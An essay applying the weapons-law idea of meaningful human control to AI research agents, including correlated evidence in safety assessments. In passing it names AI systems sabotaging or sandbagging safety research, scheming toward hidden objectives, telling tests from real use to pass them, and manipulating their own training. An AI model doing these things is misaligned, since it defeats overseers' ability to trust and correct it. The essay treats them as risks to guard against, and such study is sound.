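# Why conditions for human control of weapons do not all fit AI research

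## What human control over weapons requires, and why it is proposed for AI research

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have substantial control over a weapon's use of force, beyond pressing a button on a computer's advice. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what such control consists of, and have so far produced a written list of conditions.

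AI systems now carry out research, including research into whether other AI systems are safe. The people in charge of that research worry, as weapons diplomats do, that a human will approve the work without controlling it. One response is to use the list of conditions for human control of weapons as a model. But each condition on that list rests on assumptions about how weapons behave. Anyone deciding which conditions to impose on research needs to know what those assumptions are and whether they hold for research.

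### The phrase and its four elements

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the reasoning behind it in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for a UN meeting of experts in April 2016.

Moyes starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" is the label for the level of control these premises require. Critics called the word vague, and Moyes more or less agrees, but replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient"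 would be just as vague until somebody spells out what the control consists of. The term "attack" is more exact. It is the unit of military action that international humanitarian law (the rules on whom and what armed forces may attack and how) requires humans to judge, and it may contain several engagements, each a single application of force to a single target.

Moyes proposes four elements of human control, the first of which concerns the technology. It should be predictable, so that people can expect it to respond in certain ways. It should be reliable, meaning that it rarely fails and that, when it does, it doesn't cause the outcomes everyone wanted to avoid. It should also be transparent enough that practical users can understand how it works.

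The people planning an attack also need accurate information. They need to know what the commander wants to achieve and avoid, which kinds of object the weapon will treat as a target, how widely its blast and fragments will spread, and who and what else is in the area, especially civilians. Many people and machines may supply parts of this information, but Moyes insists that the parts must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement.

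A human also has to make that judgement and activate the weapon while the information is still accurate, because people may move. If the weapon will run for a long time, someone may need a way to stop it. The last element is accountability, which in Moyes's view must extend beyond the commander of a particular attack to the people who built and maintain the weapon and those who supplied the information.

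Moyes treats control as a matter of degree. Each element adds to human control and needs its own test of how much is enough, and Moyes leaves those tests for states to work out. The framework therefore gives anyone who borrows it a good set of questions, but they will have to set the thresholds themselves. A companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), makes the framework a little easier to apply elsewhere. It presents the same four elements and examines mechanisms that operate before, during and after a weapon's use, so that control does not depend only on the moment of firing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, funded the work to develop meaningful human control as an approach to controlling artificial intelligence, though only for weapons.

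### The list that states worked out

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. It works by consensus, so any party can block a text. By 2019 its Group of Governmental Experts had adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, is that nobody can delegate responsibility for obeying the law to a machine. Between 2024 and 2026 the group worked on the details. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on this, working from a draft known as the rolling text.

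The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the expert group (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), is a convenient reference point. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in, even if a human set the parameters of the targets beforehand. At a later United Nations session, In den Bosch distinguished more finely between picking out a particular enemy formation and naming a class of targets for the system to choose from, and counted a system that chooses within a class as autonomous.

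Conditions 1 to 5 below are measures A to E in paragraph 7 of the text's third part, which sets out how states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Condition 6 comes from the text's part on accountability, and condition 7 from a later draft, of July 2026.

1. People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular as they bear on the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
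2. Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To that end they limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself.
3. The weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and this includes modification through machine learning during the mission.
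4. Someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself, or both.
5. The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.
6. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about the weapon, since they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine, and states have effective means of investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law.
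7. The weapon's operation is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

By July, the draft no longer contained condition 5's restriction to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected, and in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it asked states to put back a limit to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Conditions 1 to 4 were still in the draft on 1 September, when Bonnie Docherty discussed each one in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement urging states to keep them.

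The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, which explains why some accounts have the meeting ending on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the last round of editing removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and with them condition 7. It also removed the mention of ethics in condition 1 and references to the design and development of weapons. The Indian news agency IANS, relaying a Washington Post report, adds in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that an AI has selected. This weakens condition 1, because reviewing the machine's choice is the clearest way for a human to do more than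 press the button.

The adopted report keeps the principle of human control. In den Bosch said it requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise it, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability, which condition 6 covers. The report replaces condition 7 with a weaker requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Condition 3 was still in the text hours before adoption, when Türkiye stated for the record at the United Nations session that the condition does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. Human Rights Watch reports no cut to conditions 2 and 4. Delegations were editing until the last night, so anyone drafting rules from these conditions should check the wording against the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as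 CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The name of the requirement also changed. The December text uses "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful", although Moyes had preferred "meaningful" partly because it does not vary with context. By September, "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only "judgment". Greece told the United Nations meeting that it preferred the older wording but could accept the new one because, in its view, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said that neither word requires constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

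The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal status unsettled.

The list can still be useful outside the weapons field. In Geneva, a single state can veto a condition it dislikes, so a condition's rejection is little evidence of whether it would work, on a weapon or on anything else. Conditions 5 and 7 deserve a trial on research as much as the conditions that were accepted.

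### What research agents do

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little step-by-step human direction. A person gives it a question or goal, and it writes code, runs experiments, reads the results, decides what to try next and writes up its findings, sometimes alongside many copies of itself.

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the AI completes half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the leading model's time horizon at about an hour, on tasks drawn mostly from software work, and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Given its age, this measurement is only a lower bound on what research agents can do in late 2026.

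This work produces findings. A finding is a claim produced by research that others may rely on, together with the evidence given for it. To rely on a finding is to use it as a basis for further research or for a decision. Some findings are much easier for a human to check than others, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly sorts the work behind them into three kinds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Alignment research is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Some work is judged by whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. Some is ordinary science, where a reviewer asks whether the data fit the hypothesis or whether the mathematics is right. Some is conceptual, such as an argument about how a much more capable AI would behave, which people can check only by thinking about it. Carlsmith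 rates humanity's record on conceptual questions as much weaker than its record in science and mathematics, which seems fair. Findings of all three kinds can go into a safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether an AI model is safe to deploy.

The main reason for an AI developer to hand safety research to an AI is time. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which capable AI speeds up the building of still more capable AI, and another in which AI speeds up the work of making such systems safe. If the first loop accelerates sharply while safety work waits for human researchers, who are slow and scarce by comparison, the humans will probably run out of time, unless developers hold back or the safety problem turns out to need little work. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. In 2022 Jan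 Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, called such a system a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith argues that building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, since anyone who could build the safe superintelligence could also build the research system.

Carlsmith also sees many ways that automating safety research could fail. Humans may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, particularly when it is conceptual. A system secretly working against its developers might sabotage the research or deliberately do worse work than it could. There may also be too little time, computing power or staff, even if the AI is able to do the work.

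So people need to keep some form of control over the process. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which the automated research runs ahead, and humans evaluate the work as it comes out and step in only when they spot a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play "a meaningful role" in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Article 36 also chose the word "meaningful", which leaves open the same question of how much human involvement is enough.

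### Why borrow from weapons

The best reason for an AI developer or regulator to look at the weapons debate is that it has spent longer than any other working out what control requires if it is to be more than nominal. Moyes's second premise, that an operator who fires because a light came on is not really in control, applies to AI research almost word for word. Suppose a team of research agents delivers several hundred pages of experiments over a weekend, with a summary saying that a new model is safe to release. On Monday a manager reads the summary and approves the release. A human was in the loop, but had about as much control as that operator. The December rolling text also has a provision against automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine suggests, and a research manager needs it as much as an artillery officer does.

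The list is also concrete. A laboratory could write each condition into its procedures, and an inspector could check for it: a limit on how long a system may run, a ban on the system changing its own goals, a means of switching it off, and a named person who answers for the result. "Keep humans in control of AI research" is too general for a laboratory to act on. States that want these weapons and states that want to ban them have also spent years negotiating the same few paragraphs, so the remaining text has at least survived some determined attempts to weaken it.

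The case against borrowing these conditions for AI research begins with the differences between a strike and a research finding. A strike is a discrete event, such as a particular weapon hitting a particular vehicle. The damage follows within moments of the decision to use force, and it is visible, or at least leaves a crater and a wreck that investigators can examine. Findings seem to differ in all these respects. They build on one another, and if one is wrong, the harm may come late, spread over many later projects and decisions, and be hard to trace to its source.

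In a made-up case, a research agent reports that a certain monitoring method catches nearly all attempts by AI models to deceive their users. The claim is mistaken, but nothing happens that day. Other agents build on the method, two laboratories adopt it, and a year later it supplies one of sixty lines of evidence in the safety assessment of a model that turns out to be deceptive. It is hard to say when in that year a commander's kind of control would have applied, or to what. However, this case was chosen to fit the contrast between weapons and research. Some findings may do immediate, visible damage, and some uses of force may be slower and less clear than in the example of the wrecked vehicle, so the contrast needs to be tested against each condition in turn.

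## How to test whether a weapons condition carries over to research

The conditions for human control of weapons differ too much to accept or reject together. For example, an off switch and a geographical limit rest on different assumptions, and research might satisfy those behind one but not the other. The test therefore consists of four questions, answered separately for each condition.

1. What is the condition for?
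2. What does it assume about the thing controlled?
3. Does research have that feature?
4. If not, would the failure remain if the research ran at human pace?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What a rule-maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Research has the feature that the condition assumes | Adopt the condition as it stands |
| Carries over in changed form | Research has a counterpart that would serve the same purpose | Reword the condition |
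| Speed failure | Research lacks the feature, but would have it at human pace | Slow the research, add people, or accept less control |
| Structural failure | Research would still lack the feature at human pace | Serve the purpose in some other way |

"Human pace" means that findings arrive no faster than the people responsible can examine them, but are otherwise unchanged. It is a thought experiment for finding the cause of a failure, so a laboratory can run it without slowing anything down.

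### What a condition is for

Negotiators seldom write down the purpose of each condition, and without knowing the purpose, nobody can tell whether a reworded condition still serves it. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive from each of the main objections to autonomous weapons a role that a human has to play.

One role is the "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or doing excessive damage. The argument for this role is that machines and people make different mistakes. In tests, image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even a weapon that outperformed soldiers on average could make a disastrous error that a soldier would have avoided. The same argument applies to research, even if AI is the better researcher, as long as people can still catch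 some of its errors.

The human must also be an "accountability attractor". A conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. If the weapon chose the target, the commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen its behaviour, and the manufacturer and the programmers can plead that their part was small or that they could not test for every battlefield. There may then be nobody to punish for an act that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject state compensation as a substitute for punishment because the two serve different purposes.

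The remaining role is called "moral agency enactor". It means that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property in war should come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. In an earlier piece, *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that people attacked by a machine cannot appeal to the humanity they share with someone on the other side.

A condition may serve more than one role. Being able to switch a weapon off mainly serves the fail-safe role, while human judgement before an attack serves the fail-safe, accountability and moral roles, so it could carry over to research for one purpose but not another. The fail-safe and accountability roles have clear counterparts in research. Someone catches a false finding before others rely on it, and someone is accountable for the finding if nobody catches it. The moral role is harder to apply to research because few findings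 decide by themselves whether anyone lives or dies.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level of control for all weapons. By default they want a human to choose the target, with or without suggestions from a program. For a purely defensive system that shoots down incoming shells, such as Israel's Iron Dome, they think human supervision with the power to veto may be enough. Research probably needs similar distinctions, because a condition that works for a mathematical proof may fail for an argument about how a future AI would behave.

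### What a condition assumes

Assumptions are harder to spot than purposes because people writing only about weapons had no reason to state them. Roff and Moyes make the assumptions easier to see by setting out their elements of control twice, once for technology in general and once for the use of force. In the general version, a person, a process or another system can intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology.

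In the weapons version, a human commander must judge each attack separately. Roff and Moyes infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions for civilians. The division into attacks thus comes from the law of war, and the general idea of control does not need it. Anything that appears only in the weapons version may well be an assumption that research does not meet.

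### Telling speed from structure

Suppose a laboratory adapts the requirement that a human review each target, so that a human must review each finding before anyone relies on it. Its research agents produce 200 findings a day, and each takes two hours to review, so reviewing them all would take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight hours each. The laboratory has one reviewer, who has less than two and a half minutes for each finding and soon approves whatever the summary recommends.

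At four findings a day, the same reviewer could spend the full two hours on each within a normal working day. The condition now works even though the findings are no different, so this was a speed failure rather than a structural one, and it doesn't show that humans can't review AI research.

A speed failure can still be a good reason not to impose a condition. Fifty reviewers cost money, and if Carlsmith is right that safety research has to keep up with the development of more capable AI, slowing the agents could make that research fall behind. Delay is less of a drawback in weapons, because far fewer people want faster wars than want faster safety research. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision becomes perfunctory when machines decide at superhuman speed, and they count it as an advantage of human control that it keeps attacks to a pace people can follow. In both fields, though,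 the objection is to the money and time a condition requires, and these may decrease.

More staff or more time can't fix a structural failure. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) starts from the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about the process. If a finding came from such a process, a reviewer couldn't meet a condition that required knowing everything relevant about it, whether they had 200 findings to review a day or one a year.

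It can be hard to tell a speed failure from a structural one. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish verified findings, which have passed an accepted check, from understood ones, which people can also explain, defend and contest. A mathematician may check an AI's proof line by line and learn that the theorem holds without learning why. More time for checking won't necessarily help, but Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding such a result as research in its own right, which may succeed. If a condition requires understanding, the failure is one of speed if people could eventually understand the result and structural if they never could. For a new proof, people may not know which kind of failure it is until someone has tried to understand it.

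### A transfer already made

Philosophers have already applied one account of human control over weapons to science, and it is a useful test case for the four questions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions.

The condition known as tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to be disposed to respond differently if those facts or reasons were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough to show that a system is tracking the right thing.

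Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Tracing fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A laboratory could easily end up in the same position if its engineers know where a research agent is unreliable but leave responsibility to a manager who signs the safety assessment without knowing this.

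Neither condition requires the human to be close to the weapon in space or time, which makes them easier to apply elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves applied them to self-driving cars. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, others have since applied the framework to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes.

Ratti adapts the two conditions to science and calls the result "epistemic control". It keeps both conditions and the view that having a human in the loop does not in itself amount to control. The main change is that methodological standards replace moral reasons. Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Tracking holds if each step conforms to the biological community's current standards, and tracing holds if one or more scientists can explain, in terms acceptable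 under those standards, how the final outcome came about. Ratti finds it unclear whether the original account allows for degrees of control, but explicitly allows for them in the new one, where control increases as the two conditions are more fully met.

Control in this sense also depends on the goal. In cancer genomics, some machine-learning models are too complex for biologists to turn into an account of how a cancer works, so tracking fails if the goal is explanation. The same models can sort tumours into types, and biologists can check the sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti argues that control is unimpaired for that goal. The argument is reasonable, but it would let a laboratory avoid a control problem by giving up the goal for which tracking fails. Ratti also warns that such tools push biologists towards the goals the tools serve well.

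By the four-question test, tracking carries over to research in changed form. Scientific work can respond to standards much as a weapon can respond to a commander's reasons, and tracking still serves as a fail-safe, since Ratti expects more control to make problems easier to spot. Tracing carries over less well. Ratti's version requires a scientist who understands how the outcome arose, but no longer requires anyone to accept responsibility for it. The condition therefore loses its accountability role, though nothing about research made this necessary. Heidari and Mohseni, who argue from the purpose of science without using weapons rules, want a named person to answer for each research question and conclusion, to endorse it for reasons they can state, and to have real authority to reject what an AI proposes. Anyone borrowing Ratti's tracing condition should add a similar requirement.

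Ratti's conclusions also may not fully apply to research agents. Ratti is fairly optimistic about machine learning in science partly because people make many of the choices in building a system, such as which data to use and whether false positives matter more than false negatives. A research agent can make many of those choices itself.

Ratti does not specify exactly what the scientists control. The term "scientific item" covers a whole project, an instrument, an experimental system or a methodology, which Ratti calls "vague and unsatisfactory" in a footnote and leaves for later work. Ratti thinks the boundaries are sharper for weapons, where the system is a drone or a tank. That may overstate the difference because, as Kozlovski points out, the framework counts a technology's social surroundings as part of the system. For a self-driving car, these include the traffic and the law. However,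 weapons have a legal unit, the attack, and research has no obvious equivalent.

### Common mistakes

The reviewer-hours example shows how easily people can mistake a problem of volume for a structural one. Academic peer review, for instance, has too few qualified referees. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that AI check the statistics, code and references, while a human reviewer evaluates the central argument and answers for the recommendation. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it wouldn't help if they couldn't judge the central argument however long they had. People can also make the opposite mistake and expect a slowdown to fix a structural problem.

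A more serious mistake is to discard a condition's purpose along with the condition. Heidari and Mohseni would like researchers to interpret their results before asking an AI for its reading, since seeing the AI's version first tends to anchor their own. This can't be enforced as a general rule, because outside supervised settings nobody can observe who thought of what first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore keep it as advice and protect its purpose by requiring authors to be able to defend their interpretation without AI, in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. They take the same approach to findings that nobody yet understands. People may use these findings, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, but the findings should be labelled as not yet understood. Researchers should first try to understand the findings that many others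 depend on or whose failure would do serious harm. The laboratory with 200 findings a day could choose what to review in the same way, which would serve the fail-safe purpose much better than abandoning review.

Comparing an ideal strike with the worst research would also skew the test. In the ideal strike, a commander sees the target, understands the weapon and has a hand on the switch throughout. Heather Roff, who developed the concept of meaningful human control with Moyes, objects to this picture in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Roff writes that the phrase always referred to processes and rules that humans create and run, never to physical control of a weapon. Nobody has ever had absolute physical control over any weapon, from slings and longbows to nuclear missiles, because people can't physically control a weapon once they have released it.

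This considerably weakens the contrast with research. If control consists of processes and rules, people can control a research agent without steering it through each step of an experiment. Science already has such processes and rules, including peer review and replication, and a laboratory can add its own before, during and after a project, as Roff and Moyes propose for weapons. Roff also does not think that a human must press a button for every engagement. A laboratory that requires separate human approval for each of its 200 findings may therefore be demanding more than the weapons framework requires.

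The contrast remains, though, because the control still has to reach individual attacks. In their paper, Roff and Moyes say that general orders from higher up the chain of command do not amount to control over an attack, and that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it and judges the new attack under the law. The processes and rules therefore have to end in a human judgement about a particular case. A laboratory could write excellent procedures for its research agents and still not meet this requirement, because it would first have to say what in research corresponds to an attack.

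## Choosing the unit that a human must judge

Under condition 1 on the states' list, a human must assess what the law requires of a weapon's effects. Nobody can do that for a whole war or would want to do it for every round from a machine gun, so someone must first divide the fighting into pieces of a manageable size. The size of those pieces determines how often a weapon must wait for a person and how much that person has to know.

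### The attack as a legal unit

In weapons control, the unit that a human must judge is the attack. Article 49 of the treaty *Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and other articles attach duties to each attack. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object counts as one only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may therefore qualify while the enemy is moving tanks across it, but not a few days later. Article 51 prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks likely to cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the advantage expected. Among other precautions, Article 57 requires attackers to do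 everything feasible to verify the objective, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the planners were wrong about the objective or the harm.

A commander can't perform these duties for a war in general, because each requires comparing a particular harm with a particular advantage at a particular time. But the Protocol doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. An attack may contain several engagements, though Moyes, in the Article 36 paper, argues that it must have some boundary in space, time or concept. *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018) reports agreement that, for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, an attack is neither a single strike nor a whole campaign. If a group of armed drones destroys twelve radars in an afternoon, a lawyer could still call it one attack or twelve.

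Autonomy makes this vagueness dangerous. Users of a weapon that can move from target to target by itself have a reason to call the whole operation one attack and judge it only once. Moyes warns that the concept of an attack could expand this way until the human judgement means nothing. A large operation may look lawful when judged by its overall expected results and still include strikes that break the law. Moyes adds that national legal reviews of new weapons wouldn't solve the problem, because the weapons would loosen the tests that the reviewers apply.

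The Protocol has one rule that limits such stretching. Article 51 classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. The rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, so it wouldn't settle the case of twelve radars in a desert.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives a stricter reading, though it acknowledges that views differ. It argues that an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, and that each attack begins when a human activates the weapon. The drones would then carry out twelve attacks, but their commander would have to judge all of them before the first, along with every other strike the drones might make while active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits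 on the targets and the surroundings. Even on this reading, the human makes one judgement in advance that has to be good enough for every strike, rather than a fresh judgement at each one.

Moyes and the ICRC both favour smaller units. Moyes wants more "granularity" in legal assessment, because someone who considers a narrower area and a shorter period can estimate the risk to civilians more accurately. A laboratory that copied this preference would have a human judge the smallest pieces of research it could.

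### Candidates in research

No treaty defines the unit that a human must judge in research, so a laboratory has to choose one. In the earlier hypothetical case, a monitoring method supposedly catches nearly all attempts by AI models to deceive their users. A laboratory could choose from at least six units for that method.

The smallest unit is one experiment. For example, a research agent runs the monitor on a thousand transcripts and counts how many of the deceptions the monitor flags. A reviewer can check the code, the data and the count, or have the whole experiment run again. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that most published computational results are never rerun because it takes a person days or weeks, and that agents can now do this work. An experiment is attractive as a unit mainly because it is easy to check. But the reviewer doesn't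 see the nine other experiments that the agent ran and left out, and has little basis for deciding whether staged transcripts are a good guide to real deception.

One claim might be that the monitor catches 98% of a certain model's attempts. A claim is close to a finding, because people quote and use it, and a reviewer can ask whether the evidence supports it. Gusev and Bernal Neira want researchers to label each claim they release to show whether a machine, other agents, an audit by sampling, or a person has checked it. Such labels would be useful whichever unit a laboratory chose. However, a reviewer who judges claims one at a time does not learn how they depend on each other.

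A paper is a familiar unit, since journals and referees already work with papers. It also presents its claims as part of an argument, which lets a referee see whether the experiments fit together. But how research is divided into papers is largely the researchers' choice. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of agents work on several scientific fields for a few weeks, then sorted the resulting notes, drafts and proofs into 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. They could probably have divided the same material into 30 papers or 90. A laboratory that needs approval for each paper can therefore choose how many approvals it needs.

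A reviewer could instead judge a whole body of work, such as everything the laboratory knows about monitoring for deception. The reviewer could then see gaps and shared assumptions that no single paper would show. But the reviewer could easily miss errors of detail, and the body of work has no fixed boundary because agents keep adding to it during the review. It resembles a military campaign, and Moyes's warning applies to it, since someone could approve it for its broad results even though it contains false findings.

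A safety assessment is better defined. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as an estimate of the probability that the next generation of an AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment concerns one model, gathers the evidence in one place and gives a number that a reviewer can dispute. But it comes late, when the monitoring method may already have shaped a year of research. In the programme the paper considers, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, so an error in one assessment can affect later ones. Many findings also never enter a safety assessment.

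The last candidate is the decision to rely on a finding, as when someone adopts the monitor for a product, uses it to filter training data, or cites it as evidence that a model is safe. The reviewer can ask whether the finding is good enough for this use, what would happen if it were false, and what else in the decision depends on the same assumptions. A monitor that misses 2% of deceptions may be fine for sorting customer complaints but far too weak to justify releasing a dangerous model. Like an attack, a decision to rely has a purpose and a time, and somebody can refuse it. But much reliance involves no decision. An agent reads a result and builds on it, perhaps hundreds of times a day. A laboratory would have to list the kinds of reliance that need a human, such as adopting a method as standard, and would miss smaller ones that slowly accumulate.

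### How sound findings support a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues explain that approving every piece of evidence for a safety assessment doesn't guarantee that the whole assessment is right. If it did, the smaller units would still be the obvious choice. Mathematical proofs do work this way, because the theorem follows if each step is valid.

Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. Each result is uncertain, and the uncertainties are linked. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of agent behaviour, the persona selection model. Someone who treated the papers as independent would then conclude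 that the risk is low when the true probability of scheming is much higher, even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

Such links can come from the agents, which may share weights, training data and the biases of the system that rewarded them, from human reviewers, who share biases, or from methods and concepts used across a field. It is easy to spot when two papers apply the same technique. But comparing papers in pairs will miss some links, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. The links can also change suddenly. If a new generation of agents learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had set this possibility aside fail together.

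### Ten tests, worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a laboratory thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then puts it through ten tests. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. The model passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349.
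- An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0000059.

The first number is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times the second. Since the laboratory started from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is now 1 in 59,050, or about 0.0017%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false. The assumption might be that the model can't tell a test from real use. If it is false, the model passes each test with probability 0.9 whether it is safe or not. For a safe model nothing changes, and the probability of ten passes is still 0.349. For an unsafe model there are two ways to pass:

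- The assumption is true (probability 0.9) and the model passes by luck: 0.9 × 0.0000059, or about 0.0000053.
- The assumption is false (probability 0.1) and the tests can't tell the difference: 0.1 × 0.349, or about 0.0349.

Together these come to about 0.0349. The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 0.0349 ÷ (0.0349 + 0.349), or about 9%. The same ten passes now give an answer more than 5,000 times the first one.

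| Tests passed | Chance the model is unsafe if the tests are independent | Chance with a 10% risk of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |

The top row shows why approving items one by one fails. For a single test, the doubtful assumption only raises the chance from 25% to 29%, so a careful reviewer could notice it, record it and reasonably approve the test. Ten reviewers could do this for ten tests without making a mistake, but if the laboratory then multiplied the results together, it would still be badly wrong about the model.

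More tests of the same kind hardly help, because the chance never falls below 1 in 11 no matter how many the model passes. Reducing the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% would lower that minimum to just under 5%. After the first few tests, the laboratory would do better to investigate the assumption than to run a hundred more.

Real correlations may be weaker or stronger than this. Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how strongly safety findings are linked. Gusev and Bernal Neira provide a little evidence from a related problem, citing research in which a panel of nine AI judges could be worth only about two independent votes. If the ten tests were also worth two, the table's second row would apply and the chance would be 10%. Because judging differs from testing, this evidence shows only that the invented numbers are not absurd.

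Bowkis and colleagues consider some ways to make the evidence manageable. An agent could pick out a few key papers, which leaves fewer links to track, but then people have to trust the agent's choice. Agents could also write a small set of new studies that condense a large body of research. The proposed score is how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the set. This would save a lot of reading, but if the original research rests on a false assumption, a set that reproduces the mistake will score well. Another approach splits the assessment into small questions that people can answer. Someone then has to combine the answers, which requires knowing how they are linked, and existing methods don't handle this well enough.

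Belief networks look more useful to me than any of these, and safety engineers have already proposed using them. They are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other and on common assumptions, but they contain only the links somebody has thought of. The calculation above amounts to a very small belief network.

### Harm also accumulates in war

A military lawyer might object that this problem isn't unique to research, because harm also builds up over a military campaign. In 1999 NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties over Yugoslavia and killed about 500 civilians. A committee reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It listed as unresolved what to include when adding up harm and advantage, and over what time and area to measure them. In an earlier case, *Kupreškić*, the tribunal's judges had suggested that repeated attacks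 in a legal grey area might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. The committee answered that lawful attacks don't amount to a crime merely because there are many of them. It understood the judges to be calling for an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of the campaign.

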